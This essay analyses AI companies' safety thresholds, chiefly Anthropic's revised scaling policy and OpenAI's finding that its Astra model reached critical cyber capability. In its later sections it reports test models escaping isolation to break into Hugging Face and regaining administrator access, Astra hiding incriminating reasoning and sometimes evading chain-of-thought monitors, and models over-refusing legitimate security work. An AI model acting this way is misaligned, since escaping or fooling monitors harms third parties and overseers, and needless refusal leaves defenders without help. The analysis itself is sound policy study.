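A precise threshold can still be in the wrong place. The most precise threshold in Anthropic's first policy was the one for self-replication, which had five sample tasks and a pass mark. In October 2024 the company downgraded it to a "checkpoint", which would prompt closer testing and faster preparation but wouldn't automatically trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic explained in its record of changes that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, and had since concluded that a model with these abilities, at the level it first considered, didn't need ASL-3 protection. The company had chosen this threshold because it needed one, and the tasks were ones that testers could write down and score.

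The testing schedule became outdated in the same way. Anthropic had promised a sixfold safety gap between its warning level and the dangerous level. It admitted a year later that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that gap, because its methods couldn't confidently predict how abilities would grow, and that it had relied on rough estimates instead. Testing every three months had also led staff to put frequency ahead of quality, and one round finished three days late because they were improving the method. The 2024 revision replaced the sixfold gap with informal forecasts and extended the interval to six months. Anthropic judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk.

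Later thresholds have needed frequent redrafting too. In February 2026 Anthropic said that its highest threshold for AI research would be met if AI doubled the pace of AI progress. Readers couldn't tell whether this meant progress in AI capabilities or in researchers' output, so in April the company specified that it meant capabilities. In July, after a question came up in discussion, it revised the definition again to make clear that a model wouldn't cross the threshold if its contribution to research only made up for other sources of progress drying up. It also began to require that progress be twice as fast as in the fastest extended period seen without significant help from AI, which made the threshold harder to reach. The company wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

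In May 2026, Anthropic also changed its threshold for novel weapons, about three months after introducing the previous wording in the February rewrite of its policy. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, a model crossed the threshold if it significantly helped attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. From May, the model had to be able to replace the scarce specialists, perhaps a few hundred people in the world, whose expertise is the main barrier to developing such weapons, but the harm only had to be comparable to COVID-19 or worse. The new version requires less harm but more ability, and it is clearer about what a tester should look for.

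Governments chose a simpler measure, the computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. An American executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models that took more than 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 as part of a wider change of policy, so its revocation doesn't show whether the thresholds were good ones.

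Training computation has advantages as a basis for a threshold. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and it doesn't depend on how skillfully a tester questions the model. Larger training runs have also tended to produce more capable models. But nobody has shown that any particular danger begins at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, and the capabilities that a given amount of computation produces change over time.

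Better training methods let a developer get the same ability from less computation. Anthropic's July policy includes an illustrative case in which efficiency triples in a year. At that rate, a model trained three years later with just under 10²⁵ operations would match one trained with 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations using the original methods, so a threshold fixed at 10²⁵ would let through 27 times as much effective training as intended. Cheaper hardware has the opposite effect, because more developers can afford to cross the threshold each year, and a limit meant for a few leading models gradually covers many ordinary ones.

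A threshold on training computation also leaves out the computation used to run a model. Developers now improve a model's answers by having it work through a problem at length, or by running many attempts and choosing the best. The same model can therefore be much more capable when someone with a large budget runs it, and a regulator who looks only at its training would not see the difference.

The EU AI Act leaves some room to correct a misplaced threshold. The Commission can change the threshold, and it can designate a model below it as posing a systemic risk on other grounds. A developer whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model doesn't pose such a risk. The threshold therefore determines which developers have to answer questions first, but officials can still use other evidence to reach a decision.

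### Drawing the line low on purpose

A company or regulator that doesn't know where the danger starts can put a rough line well below the likely danger and accept that it will sometimes act unnecessarily. Whether this is sensible depends mostly on the cost of acting. Suppose a safeguard costs *C*, the harm it would prevent is *H*, and the chance that the model is dangerous enough to cause that harm is *q*. The safeguard is worth having if *q* × *H* is greater than *C*. When *C* is small relative to *H*, a small *q* is enough and a rough estimate will do. When the required response is a pause that could last for years, *C* is much larger and the company needs a far better estimate of *q*, which it lacks in the grey zone.

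Anthropic's use of ASL-3 in May 2025 is the best example of a low threshold working. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below the biological threshold to need only ASL-2 safeguards, but it had improved on tasks related to weapons. Anthropic decided to put stronger safeguards on its next most advanced model even if it hadn't established that they were necessary. It wanted to have them ready before they might be required and to start finding their faults.

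Claude Opus 4 then did clearly better than its predecessor on the main tests, and some outside testers said it performed differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic applied the safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, and said it might remove them if further study showed they were unnecessary. Anthropic released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under ASL-2.

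Anthropic's safeguards were modest enough to justify adopting them on a suspicion. Separate AI systems checked requests and answers in real time and blocked a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons. The checks added a moderate amount of computation and sometimes blocked legitimate questions, though vetted users such as researchers could get exemptions. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find ways around the filters and tightened the security of its model weights. It later described the cost to the company as reasonable. It has kept the safeguards since, and in its July 2026 policy promised to maintain or improve them.

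The badly drawn earlier thresholds contributed to this success. Anthropic started work on ASL-3 safeguards in 2023, when its definition of what would trigger them was partly a placeholder, so the filters were ready in 2025 when the evidence became unclear. A company that had waited for proof would not have had them ready. METR's author similarly recommends that companies build safeguards before a trial shows they are needed, because such filters take months to develop and get better with use.

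The author also explains that being late can be tolerable when a company runs a model on its own computers, because it can strengthen the safeguards if a later trial shows they are too weak. Several months of slightly higher risk may then be acceptable if misuse is unlikely. A company that publishes its model's weights can't take them back, so it has much more reason to set its threshold low and to test before release.

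A low threshold can trigger a safeguard only if that safeguard already exists, and Anthropic had no protection against the strongest state attackers that it could switch on as a precaution. Anthropic's uncertainty was reason enough to protect Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, but the company found that the same uncertainty gave it only a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

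## What a badly placed threshold costs while it is kept

A company can amend a threshold that turns out to be in the wrong place, but this takes time. Karnofsky began pushing Anthropic to rewrite its policy in February 2025, and the company adopted the new version a year later. His account of working under the old policy in the meantime suggests that a bad threshold can delay useful work, draw effort towards the safeguard it names and away from better ones, put pressure on the people who judge whether a model has crossed it, and turn people against safety work in general.

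Karnofsky is not neutral, since he led the rewrite and works for a company that the old policy might have forced to stop. But he also helped design the original approach, takes responsibility for some of its faults, and thinks Anthropic would not have had one of its successes without the old policy. OpenAI provides a second test, because one of its models reached the top level of the company's framework in August 2026.

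### Delay

A threshold causes delay when a model reaches it before the required safeguard is ready. The length of the delay depends on how hard the safeguard is to build, which may have little to do with how dangerous the model is. In early 2026, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the next thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research within two years. Staff generally understood the policy to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers once they did. Karnofsky thought Anthropic could provide that protection in time only by stopping model development, perhaps for years, or by restricting its models so tightly that the effect would be much the same.

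During such a pause the company loses sales, and its customers go without the model. The benefit to the world depends on the company's rivals. Karnofsky believes that some companies not far behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. If one of them reached the same capability six months later with weaker safeguards, the pause would have given the world six months at most.

Thresholds are sometimes meant to cause delay, so a delay is needless only if the model was safe enough to continue with or the extra time did not improve safety. Karnofsky accepts that a unilateral pause might one day be right. He objects to promising one in advance, especially one that starts when a company first believes its models are dangerous, because the company may then be unable to convince anyone else for a long time. Anthropic never had to pause under the old policy, so the size of this cost remains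 a forecast.

### Effort drawn to the named safeguard

Anthropic's ASL-3 standard required security that would protect model weights, so its security staff concentrated on a few measures suited to that goal. The most prominent was a limit on how fast data can leave the company's systems. Model weights fill very large files, so the limit makes them slow to copy and a thief more likely to be caught. Karnofsky thinks this was a reasonable bet, but he worries that it took attention from the many small, dull improvements that protect a company against all sorts of intruders. He is no longer sure that protecting the weights should have come first.

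Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant that even a technically skilled employee with authorized access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not cover such insiders, and he suspects that Anthropic would have met this easier version without the limit on outgoing data. If he is right, the company's largest security project made no difference to whether it met the standard under either reading.

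The problem was worse at ASL-4, where the goals were too remote to organize work around and the urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3 disappeared. Staff could either attempt ambitious projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements did not take effect soon.

That urgency had improved defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to ignore its restrictions. Karnofsky says researchers prioritized the ASL-3 filters, which block requests for help with weapons, largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks. He believes Anthropic would not have become as good at this without something very like the policy.

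Inventing the filters was only part of the work. Engineers had to build them into the systems that serve customers and keep them running cheaply as the filters and systems changed. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partner companies selling access to the models ran the same filters. These people had different managers and priorities, and did not all agree about what was dangerous. Without a shared goal, some would have made time for the filters and others would not, and a filter protects very little if people can reach the model by a route that lacks it. A published goal, backed by the company's leaders, gave the official in charge of the policy a reason to be involved in each of these decisions.

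Anthropic also had to write a public report explaining why it believed it met the standard. Karnofsky found that writing the report showed the team where the defenses were weakest. Later, when someone proposed loosening a filter, colleagues would point out that the company would have to explain the change in its next update.

He remains unsure whether resisting jailbreaks on a narrow set of topics was worth the effort. Weaker protection across more topics might have been better, and the danger in question, amateurs making chemical or biological weapons, is not the one that worries him most. He concludes that a threshold motivates people when its goal is ambitious, achievable and clearly useful. He compares this to a race, in which a runner goes faster chasing a personal best than a world record.

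A weakness of this test is that staff will call a goal achievable if they can see how to reach it at the company's present pace, so a company that adopts only achievable goals will rarely have to slow down. A goal based on the danger can be impractical, but outsiders can use it to see how far the company's protection falls short.

### Pressure on the people who judge

Someone inside the company has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed the higher weapons or research threshold would have required the company to pause or slow down unilaterally. Karnofsky expected that to damage the company greatly for little public benefit. He says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards were on course to be strong enough, though he doesn't think Anthropic made any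 unreasonable decisions as a result.

This problem gets worse as the consequence becomes more severe. Suppose test results convince a reviewer that there is a 30% chance a model has crossed the threshold. If the consequence is a better filter, the reviewer can accept it on that evidence. If the consequence is a pause of several years, the reviewer will probably ask for more tests, look for flaws in the old ones and wait until the chance is nearer 90%. Eighteenth-century English juries did something similar when they undervalued stolen goods to save thieves from hanging. A stricter penalty can therefore make a threshold take effect later.

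Under Anthropic's new policy, regular reports describe the level of risk but don't have to show that the company has met a set standard. Karnofsky expects honest reports to be easier to write when a frank conclusion doesn't shut down the business. That is plausible, but outsiders can't easily test it, because they can't see which conclusions staff avoided under the old policy and have only his word that none of them was unreasonable. The same evidence also supports a different remedy, which is to keep the consequence but let someone with less to lose make the decision.

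### Backlash

Finally, Karnofsky worries that costly rules with small benefits make people hostile to all safety work. Staff who think a requirement is pointless may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. A company that adopted a threshold mainly to look responsible will drop it once it becomes expensive, and outsiders who think the rule is unreasonable may agree with the company. The employees who argued for the rule then lose influence over the next decision.

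He presents this as a risk, and there is little evidence from AI so far. In OpenAI's case, not pausing might have caused the backlash. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more of the company's researchers would have left if it had not paused. Several senior safety staff had already left. Keeping an expensive commitment may annoy a company's customers and sales team, but ignoring it can drive away the people who know how to make its models safe.

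### OpenAI reaches its top threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical needs them during development, even if OpenAI never intends to release it.

The Critical threshold for cybersecurity has two alternative conditions, and a model needs to meet only one:

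- With suitable tools, it can find and develop working zero-day exploits, of every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems without human help. A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about.
- It can plan and carry out new kinds of cyberattack from start to finish against well-protected targets, given only a general goal.

At the Critical threshold, OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security standards that a Critical model requires. The company had left those standards for later, much as Anthropic had with ASL-4, and gave itself the job of writing them, so the halt would last only as long as OpenAI took to decide what was enough.

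OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company "cannot rule out" Critical ability in an unreleased model called Astra. The company had decided this the night before, based on several days of internal tests and the opinions of experts. Without waiting for proof, it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring the model whenever it acted as an agent, and strengthened the protection of its weights.

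The halt was partial. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by August 18 some Astra training and testing met the new requirements, while a significant number of other tasks remained paused. On a strict reading of the framework, everything should have stopped until the standards existed. On a more generous reading, OpenAI set the standards when it made the finding and stopped only the work that fell short. It is hard to choose between these readings because OpenAI did not publish the share of Astra work it stopped.

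OpenAI confirmed the finding on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. The company worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's strongest released model, and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate tests run by experts, it found new flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

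OpenAI released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. Most users got a version that refuses advanced security tasks. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features* that full access went to a small group that included the US government and organizations protecting critical infrastructure. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the models into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

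### The threshold and the breach

OpenAI was already slowing down before the Astra finding. In July, models undergoing cybersecurity tests had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to a research model it never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part, and Astra was not involved. OpenAI adds in its technical report on the breach that another model from Astra's family, with different later training, had regained administrator access to one of the company's own systems in a related episode on July 19.

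OpenAI has monitors that check a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, for signs of dangerous behavior, but they were not running on these tests. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the research model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

The breach and the Astra finding came within weeks of each other, but the dates and scope of the measures OpenAI took that summer help to distinguish those prompted by the threshold from those prompted by the breach.

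| Measure | Main cause | Reason for the attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Shutting down the research model and its relatives, from late July | Breach | OpenAI began this about two weeks before the Astra finding |
| Two-week pause in some training of models meant for release | Breach | OpenAI tied it to the breach in its September account |
| Monitoring of training and tests that use tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Breach | It applies whether or not a model is Critical |
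| Pausing Astra work that fell short of the new security requirements | Threshold | OpenAI announced it with the finding on August 7 |
| Monitoring of all other tool use by Astra | Threshold | OpenAI added it because of the finding |
| Holding back the largest planned training run until August 28 | Both | OpenAI cited the breach, the Astra finding and fast progress in its research |
| Limits on Astra's security abilities at release | Threshold | They address the abilities that made the model Critical |

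OpenAI's explanations changed. On August 18 it told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Two weeks later a spokesperson told Forlini that Astra was some weeks late "because everything was paused after Hugging Face", and that the company had then taken extra time to make the launch safe. The second explanation fits the dates better. A company also has a reason to prefer the first, since following a policy looks better than reacting to an accident.

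OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses additional compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, which is the computation used to run a model. That is much less than 20% of the company's total computing. If the monitored work made up a quarter of the total, for example, monitoring would add 5%. Much of the monitoring covers models below the Critical threshold, so OpenAI would have to pay for it even if Astra had never been found Critical. The threshold added monitoring of the rest of Astra's tool use inside the company. At release, OpenAI extended monitoring to customers' tool use, at what OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls "significant compute cost".

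### Whether OpenAI's costs were needless

In the Astra case, OpenAI acted on a suspicion, confirmed it 25 days later, and released the model two days after that. OpenAI says meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research, but it has given no figure. The rule from the discussion of low thresholds still gives a sense of scale. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Precautions that cost $1 billion and guarded against $200 billion in damage would have been worth taking if they lowered the probability of that damage by more than half a percentage point.

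OpenAI also ran its current monitors over records of the July tests and found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. The company chose the test and had improved the monitors with hindsight, so the result probably makes them look better than they are, but a day's warning would still have been useful.

This benefit may shrink. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers instructed it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. If later models get better at evading monitors, a requirement to monitor the chain of thought could become both burdensome and ineffective, and OpenAI would face the problem Karnofsky described with model weights. The company says it is working on ways to check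 a model without relying on its written reasoning.

The safety checks also hindered people with legitimate uses for the model. OpenAI warned that they would sometimes interrupt harmless work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security. Defenders need many of the same skills as attackers, so a filter that stops one group tends to stop the other. During the July attack, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to respond, but they refused, so it turned to an open Chinese model.

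The previous generation of OpenAI's models illustrates how much a general restriction can block. According to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of requests for advanced security work. A version for approved defenders, without the outer filters, answered 2%, which suggests that most of the refusals came from the model itself. A version trained for security specialists answered 95%. A company can avoid most of these refusals if it can identify trustworthy users, and OpenAI plans to widen defenders' access to Astra in stages. Until it does, some defenders are going without help that might be safe to give them.

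Anthropic's decision in the same month raises the question of whether OpenAI's pause was necessary. Days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic said its own most capable models didn't need one as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Its models had also gained unauthorized access to outside systems during testing, after staff accidentally left them connected to the internet. The two companies may have had different models and safeguards. If their situations were similar, either OpenAI paused unnecessarily or Anthropic took a risk it should not have taken, but their announcements don't give enough information to tell which.

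OpenAI released Astra within four weeks of the first finding, perhaps partly because it wrote the standard for ending the halt and could choose one it was able to meet in that time. Anthropic's staff faced requirements based on what would make the risk low, and concluded that meeting them might take years. OpenAI may have found a quicker route to adequate safety, or it may have accepted less safety. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, took the favorable view, arguing that slowing down should mean giving a company enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard, however long that takes. The result of that approach depends almost entirely on who decides what is reasonable.

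The July breach also suggests that the Critical threshold was too high, or that OpenAI applied it too late. OpenAI called Astra the first model it had placed at that level, so it had not placed the research model there, even though that model had worked with others to break into another company's systems through previously unknown flaws. That comes close to the second condition for Critical. OpenAI had aimed its monitoring at the work it considered most dangerous, mainly its largest training runs and its models in everyday internal use, and the breach came from a test outside both. While a threshold set too low wastes money, one set too high or checked too late can leave a dangerous model without the protection the company had already decided such a model would need.

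### A rule that could not bend

Long records of the problems a badly placed threshold causes exist only outside AI. In 1958 the US Congress added the Delaney Clause to the law on food additives. The clause barred any additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, at any dose. Congress passed a similar rule for colorings in 1960.

The clause made sense given what scientists knew at the time. Nobody could say with confidence how much of a cancer-causing substance was safe to eat, and banning it at any dose meant regulators did not have to argue with manufacturers about the amount. Chemists later learned to detect far smaller traces, so residues that would once have gone unnoticed now counted. Toxicologists also learned to estimate the risk from small doses, and some of the risks turned out to be tiny. The wording stayed the same, but the clause caught more and more substances that posed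 little danger.

All but the first of Karnofsky's costs are easy to recognize in the case of saccharin. In 1977 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) moved to ban it after studies found bladder tumors in rats. It was the only artificial sweetener on the American market, and the public was furious. Within months Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Congress dropped the label requirement in 2000, after scientists concluded that saccharin was unlikely to cause cancer in people.

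Under the clause, regulators could also refuse a new pesticide because it posed a very small cancer risk, while a more dangerous older one stayed in use because they had approved it before anyone tested it properly. A committee of the National Research Council called this the Delaney paradox in 1987.

In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency tried to get around the clause by allowing pesticide residues in processed food if the lifetime cancer risk was negligible, which it took to mean about one in a million. Campaigners sued, and in 1992 a federal appeals court held in *Les v. Reilly* that the clause had no exception for small risks and that only Congress could create one. In 1996 Congress removed pesticide residues from the clause and instead required a "reasonable certainty" that they would do no harm, with extra protection for children.

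The clause still applies to other additives and to colorings. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of the dye Red No. 3 in food and swallowed medicines because high doses had caused cancer in male rats. The agency said that the dye does this through a hormonal process that does not occur in people, and that the evidence did not show a danger to human health. It had ended the dye's use in cosmetics on the same grounds in 1990. Although the clause allows no exceptions, the agency did not apply it to the dye in food for another 35 years, after campaigners had petitioned for a ban.

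AI companies could repeat part of this history when they act because they "cannot rule out" a danger. As models improve, they pass more of the easy tests, so companies will be unable to rule out dangerous abilities in more and more models, including some harmless ones. OpenAI and Anthropic have been able to tolerate this so far because filters and monitoring are affordable. A ban or long pause triggered for the same reason would become harder to justify with each new model.

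The comparison is weaker on how long a mistake lasts. An agency had to obey the Delaney Clause even if it thought the clause was wrong, and campaigners could sue to enforce it. Anthropic's policy alone gave nobody grounds to sue the company for breaking it. Congress took 38 years to change the rule for pesticides, while Anthropic took one year to give up its promise to pause.

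## What happens when a threshold is abandoned

Anthropic gave up its promise to pause on February 24, 2026, before any of its models had required a pause. By acting early, it avoided the position of the American regulators who had to enforce the Delaney Clause long after they had stopped believing in it. But many people had relied on the promise, and if they now trust the company less, its next promise will do less good. How much credibility a company loses this way depends on what it gave up, how it explained the change and who was paying attention.

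### What Anthropic changed

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last edition before the change, Anthropic promised the public that it wouldn't build or release a model able to cause a catastrophe until its safeguards kept the risks acceptable. Except under the escape clause, the promise applied whatever rivals did.

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic kept part of the old promise as its own plan and turned the rest into recommendations for the whole industry, writing that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

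| Subject | Old policy | From February 24, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Anthropic would pause training or delay release if its safeguards weren't ready | No general promise; a delay in two situations that depend on rivals |
| Amateurs making chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Still promised, whatever rivals do |
| Theft of model weights by states | Expected at ASL-4, which Anthropic never fully defined | Recommended to the industry, at roughly RAND's SL4 |
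| Safeguards for later models | Levels set out in advance | No fixed list; developers should make a strong argument that the risk is low |
| Automated AI research | Anthropic would make a case that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Recommended to the industry; Anthropic promises security research, monitoring and reports |
| Public reporting | Reports on abilities and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months |
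| Targets | The requirements of the next level | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals that don't bind the company |

Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models, which could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, in two situations. First, if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can already make that argument, it will delay its own until it matches them. Anthropic also promises a significant effort to match any rival's better safeguard that it could adopt at similar cost, but it does not promise to delay a model while it does so.

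Each of these promises depends on knowing a good deal about other companies' unreleased models and private safeguards. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic often can't know this. When it is unsure, it has no duty to delay, whereas under the old policy it had to pause unless it could point to a reckless rival. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and might lower them if rivals did less, but now starts from weaker ones and will raise them if rivals do more or if it has a clear lead.

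In April 2026 the company added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. It can keep that promise without ever pausing.

Anthropic's main addition is the Risk Report. In each one, the company describes the dangers it has considered, the evidence about its models and the safeguards in place, then assesses the overall risk and explains why it thinks the benefits justify it. The reports cover every publicly released model and internal models that add significant risk, including any that Anthropic uses for large-scale autonomous research. Williams and Freund value this because a model can be dangerous before its release, and they know of no other leading company that explains such decisions in a structured way.

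Anthropic can conclude in a Risk Report that the danger is high and carry on. If it carries on partly because rivals impose similar risks anyway, it must compare its safeguards with theirs and describe what it has done to warn the public and press for regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report. An independent expert must review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. The chief executive, the official in charge of the policy, the board or the Trust decides whether Anthropic has removed that much, though ordinary staff can read the full text and object. Anthropic says it is already running trial reviews.

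The Roadmap became the means of motivating staff. Its goals include unconventional security research projects and a method of attacking Anthropic's own safeguards that finds more weaknesses than the hundreds of outsiders Anthropic pays to look for them. Another goal is a central record of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for suspicious behavior by people or models. Anthropic may change these goals, but says it will try not to weaken them simply because it has failed to reach them.

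Anthropic also changed which dangers it covers. It added sabotage by AI systems with wide access to sensitive work, and removed radiological and nuclear weapons. It stopped mentioning cyberattacks, which it had listed as a subject for further assessment. Williams and Freund found no explanation for the removals and suggest that the company may have come to think a catastrophe from these sources unlikely. Less than six months later, OpenAI placed Astra at its highest threshold because of the model's hacking ability.

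Anthropic's main argument for the change was that safety depends on all developers. If one stopped to build safeguards and the others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. The withdrawal, like the original pledge, was therefore based on a forecast, this time about competitors rather than dangerous models.

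### GovAI's three options

Williams and Freund compare three things Anthropic could have done if it expected to reach a threshold without the safeguards it had promised.

Anthropic could have kept its promise and paused, but by its own account it would then have fallen behind and lost its ability to do safety research. It could have used the escape clause to proceed without breaking the promise, but it would have had to argue that its model added little to the risk already coming from rivals. That would have given it a reason to make this argument even when it wasn't true. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and add other measures, as it did.

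Williams and Freund prefer the open withdrawal because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company won't follow. They reached this view gradually. Their first reaction was "rather negative", mainly because the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks. They still think that a pause would have been a credible warning, and that a Risk Report that describes a high risk but justifies a release won't get the same response. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

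Williams and Freund's preference depends on their doubt that Anthropic would ever pause, which made them think it gave up little by saying so. Someone who thought the company had a one in five chance of keeping its word in an emergency would see a larger loss. Karnofsky went further and doubted that any leading company would slow down much because of such a policy. OpenAI's partial halt to work on Astra in August, though it lasted only weeks, suggests he was too confident.

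Openly withdrawing a threshold also leaves some of the incentive to understate risk in place. Anthropic now faces extra duties if it finds the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead by comparing itself with rivals. A company can avoid such duties by concluding that the risk isn't high. This puts much less pressure on staff than the threat of a pause, but in the same direction.

Anthropic also had options between these three. It could have kept a pause of limited length, or let an outside body decide when a pause was necessary. Williams and Freund suggest less demanding promises the company could have made unconditionally, such as minimum spending or staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases a model above a certain level. They also argue that if rivals are the main obstacle, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation.

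Karnofsky considered leaving the old pledge in place and publishing the new plan as what Anthropic would do if it ever used the escape clause. He didn't think this would clearly have been a mistake. But staff would have had two incompatible plans to work from, and he expected that using the clause would alarm nobody and teach other companies that they could drop commitments that became inconvenient. He preferred to revise the policy on principle before a deadline forced a change. Revising early helps Anthropic's credibility in one respect, since nobody can say that it changed the rule to release a particular model.

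### The charge of broken promises

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, and had made it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. He did thank the company for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its pledge, which he thought showed more integrity than breaking it quietly later.

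Much of his evidence comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where AI safety researchers debate. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would keep the company from backing out of its commitments. Some told him that the company was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers. These conversations were private, but a written exchange supports his account. When a critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the pledge and called the criticism lazy. After Anthropic revised the policy, Hubinger said he had meant only that the conditions were clearly stated, not that the company would never change them.

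The commenter aysja objected to treating the change as just another of the revisions Anthropic had always planned. People expected the company to adjust its safeguards as it learned, aysja argued, but not to remove the link between a dangerous ability and a pause. That link was the main reason many of them had supported the policy, and some had made career decisions because of it. Mowshowitz agreed.

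Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself irrevocably, and wishes the first version of the policy hadn't given that impression. But he points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had specifically said it might relax its safeguards if rivals didn't have similar ones. He thinks people should expect a new kind of policy to change drastically, and says he would have argued for a far less ambitious first version if he had known they would treat it as sacred. He also said he had seen surprisingly few specific examples of who had promised what, and who had made important plans because of it. Habryka agrees that Karnofsky himself had been consistent, and says his complaint is about other employees.

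Another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, conceded more, writing that many staff in 2023 and 2024, including himself, had presented the commitments as much more ironclad than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgment. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, had accused the company of using the pledge to dismiss critics, to recruit people worried about safety, and to argue for voluntary promises when governments were more open to strict regulation. Thomas agreed that the pledge had helped somewhat with recruitment. On regulation, he replied that companies had tried the rules first partly to see whether they worked, and that it was better to discover a bad rule in a company's policy than in a law.

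Thomas also said that early discussion of a policy like the new one was widely visible to staff from January 2025. Anthropic was still publishing the old pledge as a public commitment that May. Discussing the change didn't mean the company had decided on it, and Mowshowitz learned that the board had approved it only shortly before it took effect. But for about a year, outsiders had no way of knowing that the promise's future was in serious doubt inside the company.

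Anthropic followed its own amendment procedure, so it broke no written rule. But its critics have the stronger argument about what its staff led people to expect. That matters because people act on what they believe was promised, and few who relied on this promise would have weighed the amendment clause against repeated assurances from employees.

Some critics who think Anthropic broke a promise don't think it should have kept it. Habryka called the old policy unworkable and said the company should never have published it. He thinks Anthropic was right to abandon the policy, but that people should still hold the company accountable for breaking its word. Mowshowitz reports that almost nobody thought Anthropic should pause purely because it had said it would, even among people who want it to pause for other reasons.

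### A statement on the eve of the stock market launch

The issue returned in November 2026, when Anthropic first sold shares to the public. On November 18, the day before the sale, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declared that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company" and had "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They accused it of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning of the dangers, and of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public.

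*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organizers' three charges against Anthropic were the February revision, its advertising of self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, and its lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart. *AISN #86*, the Center's newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

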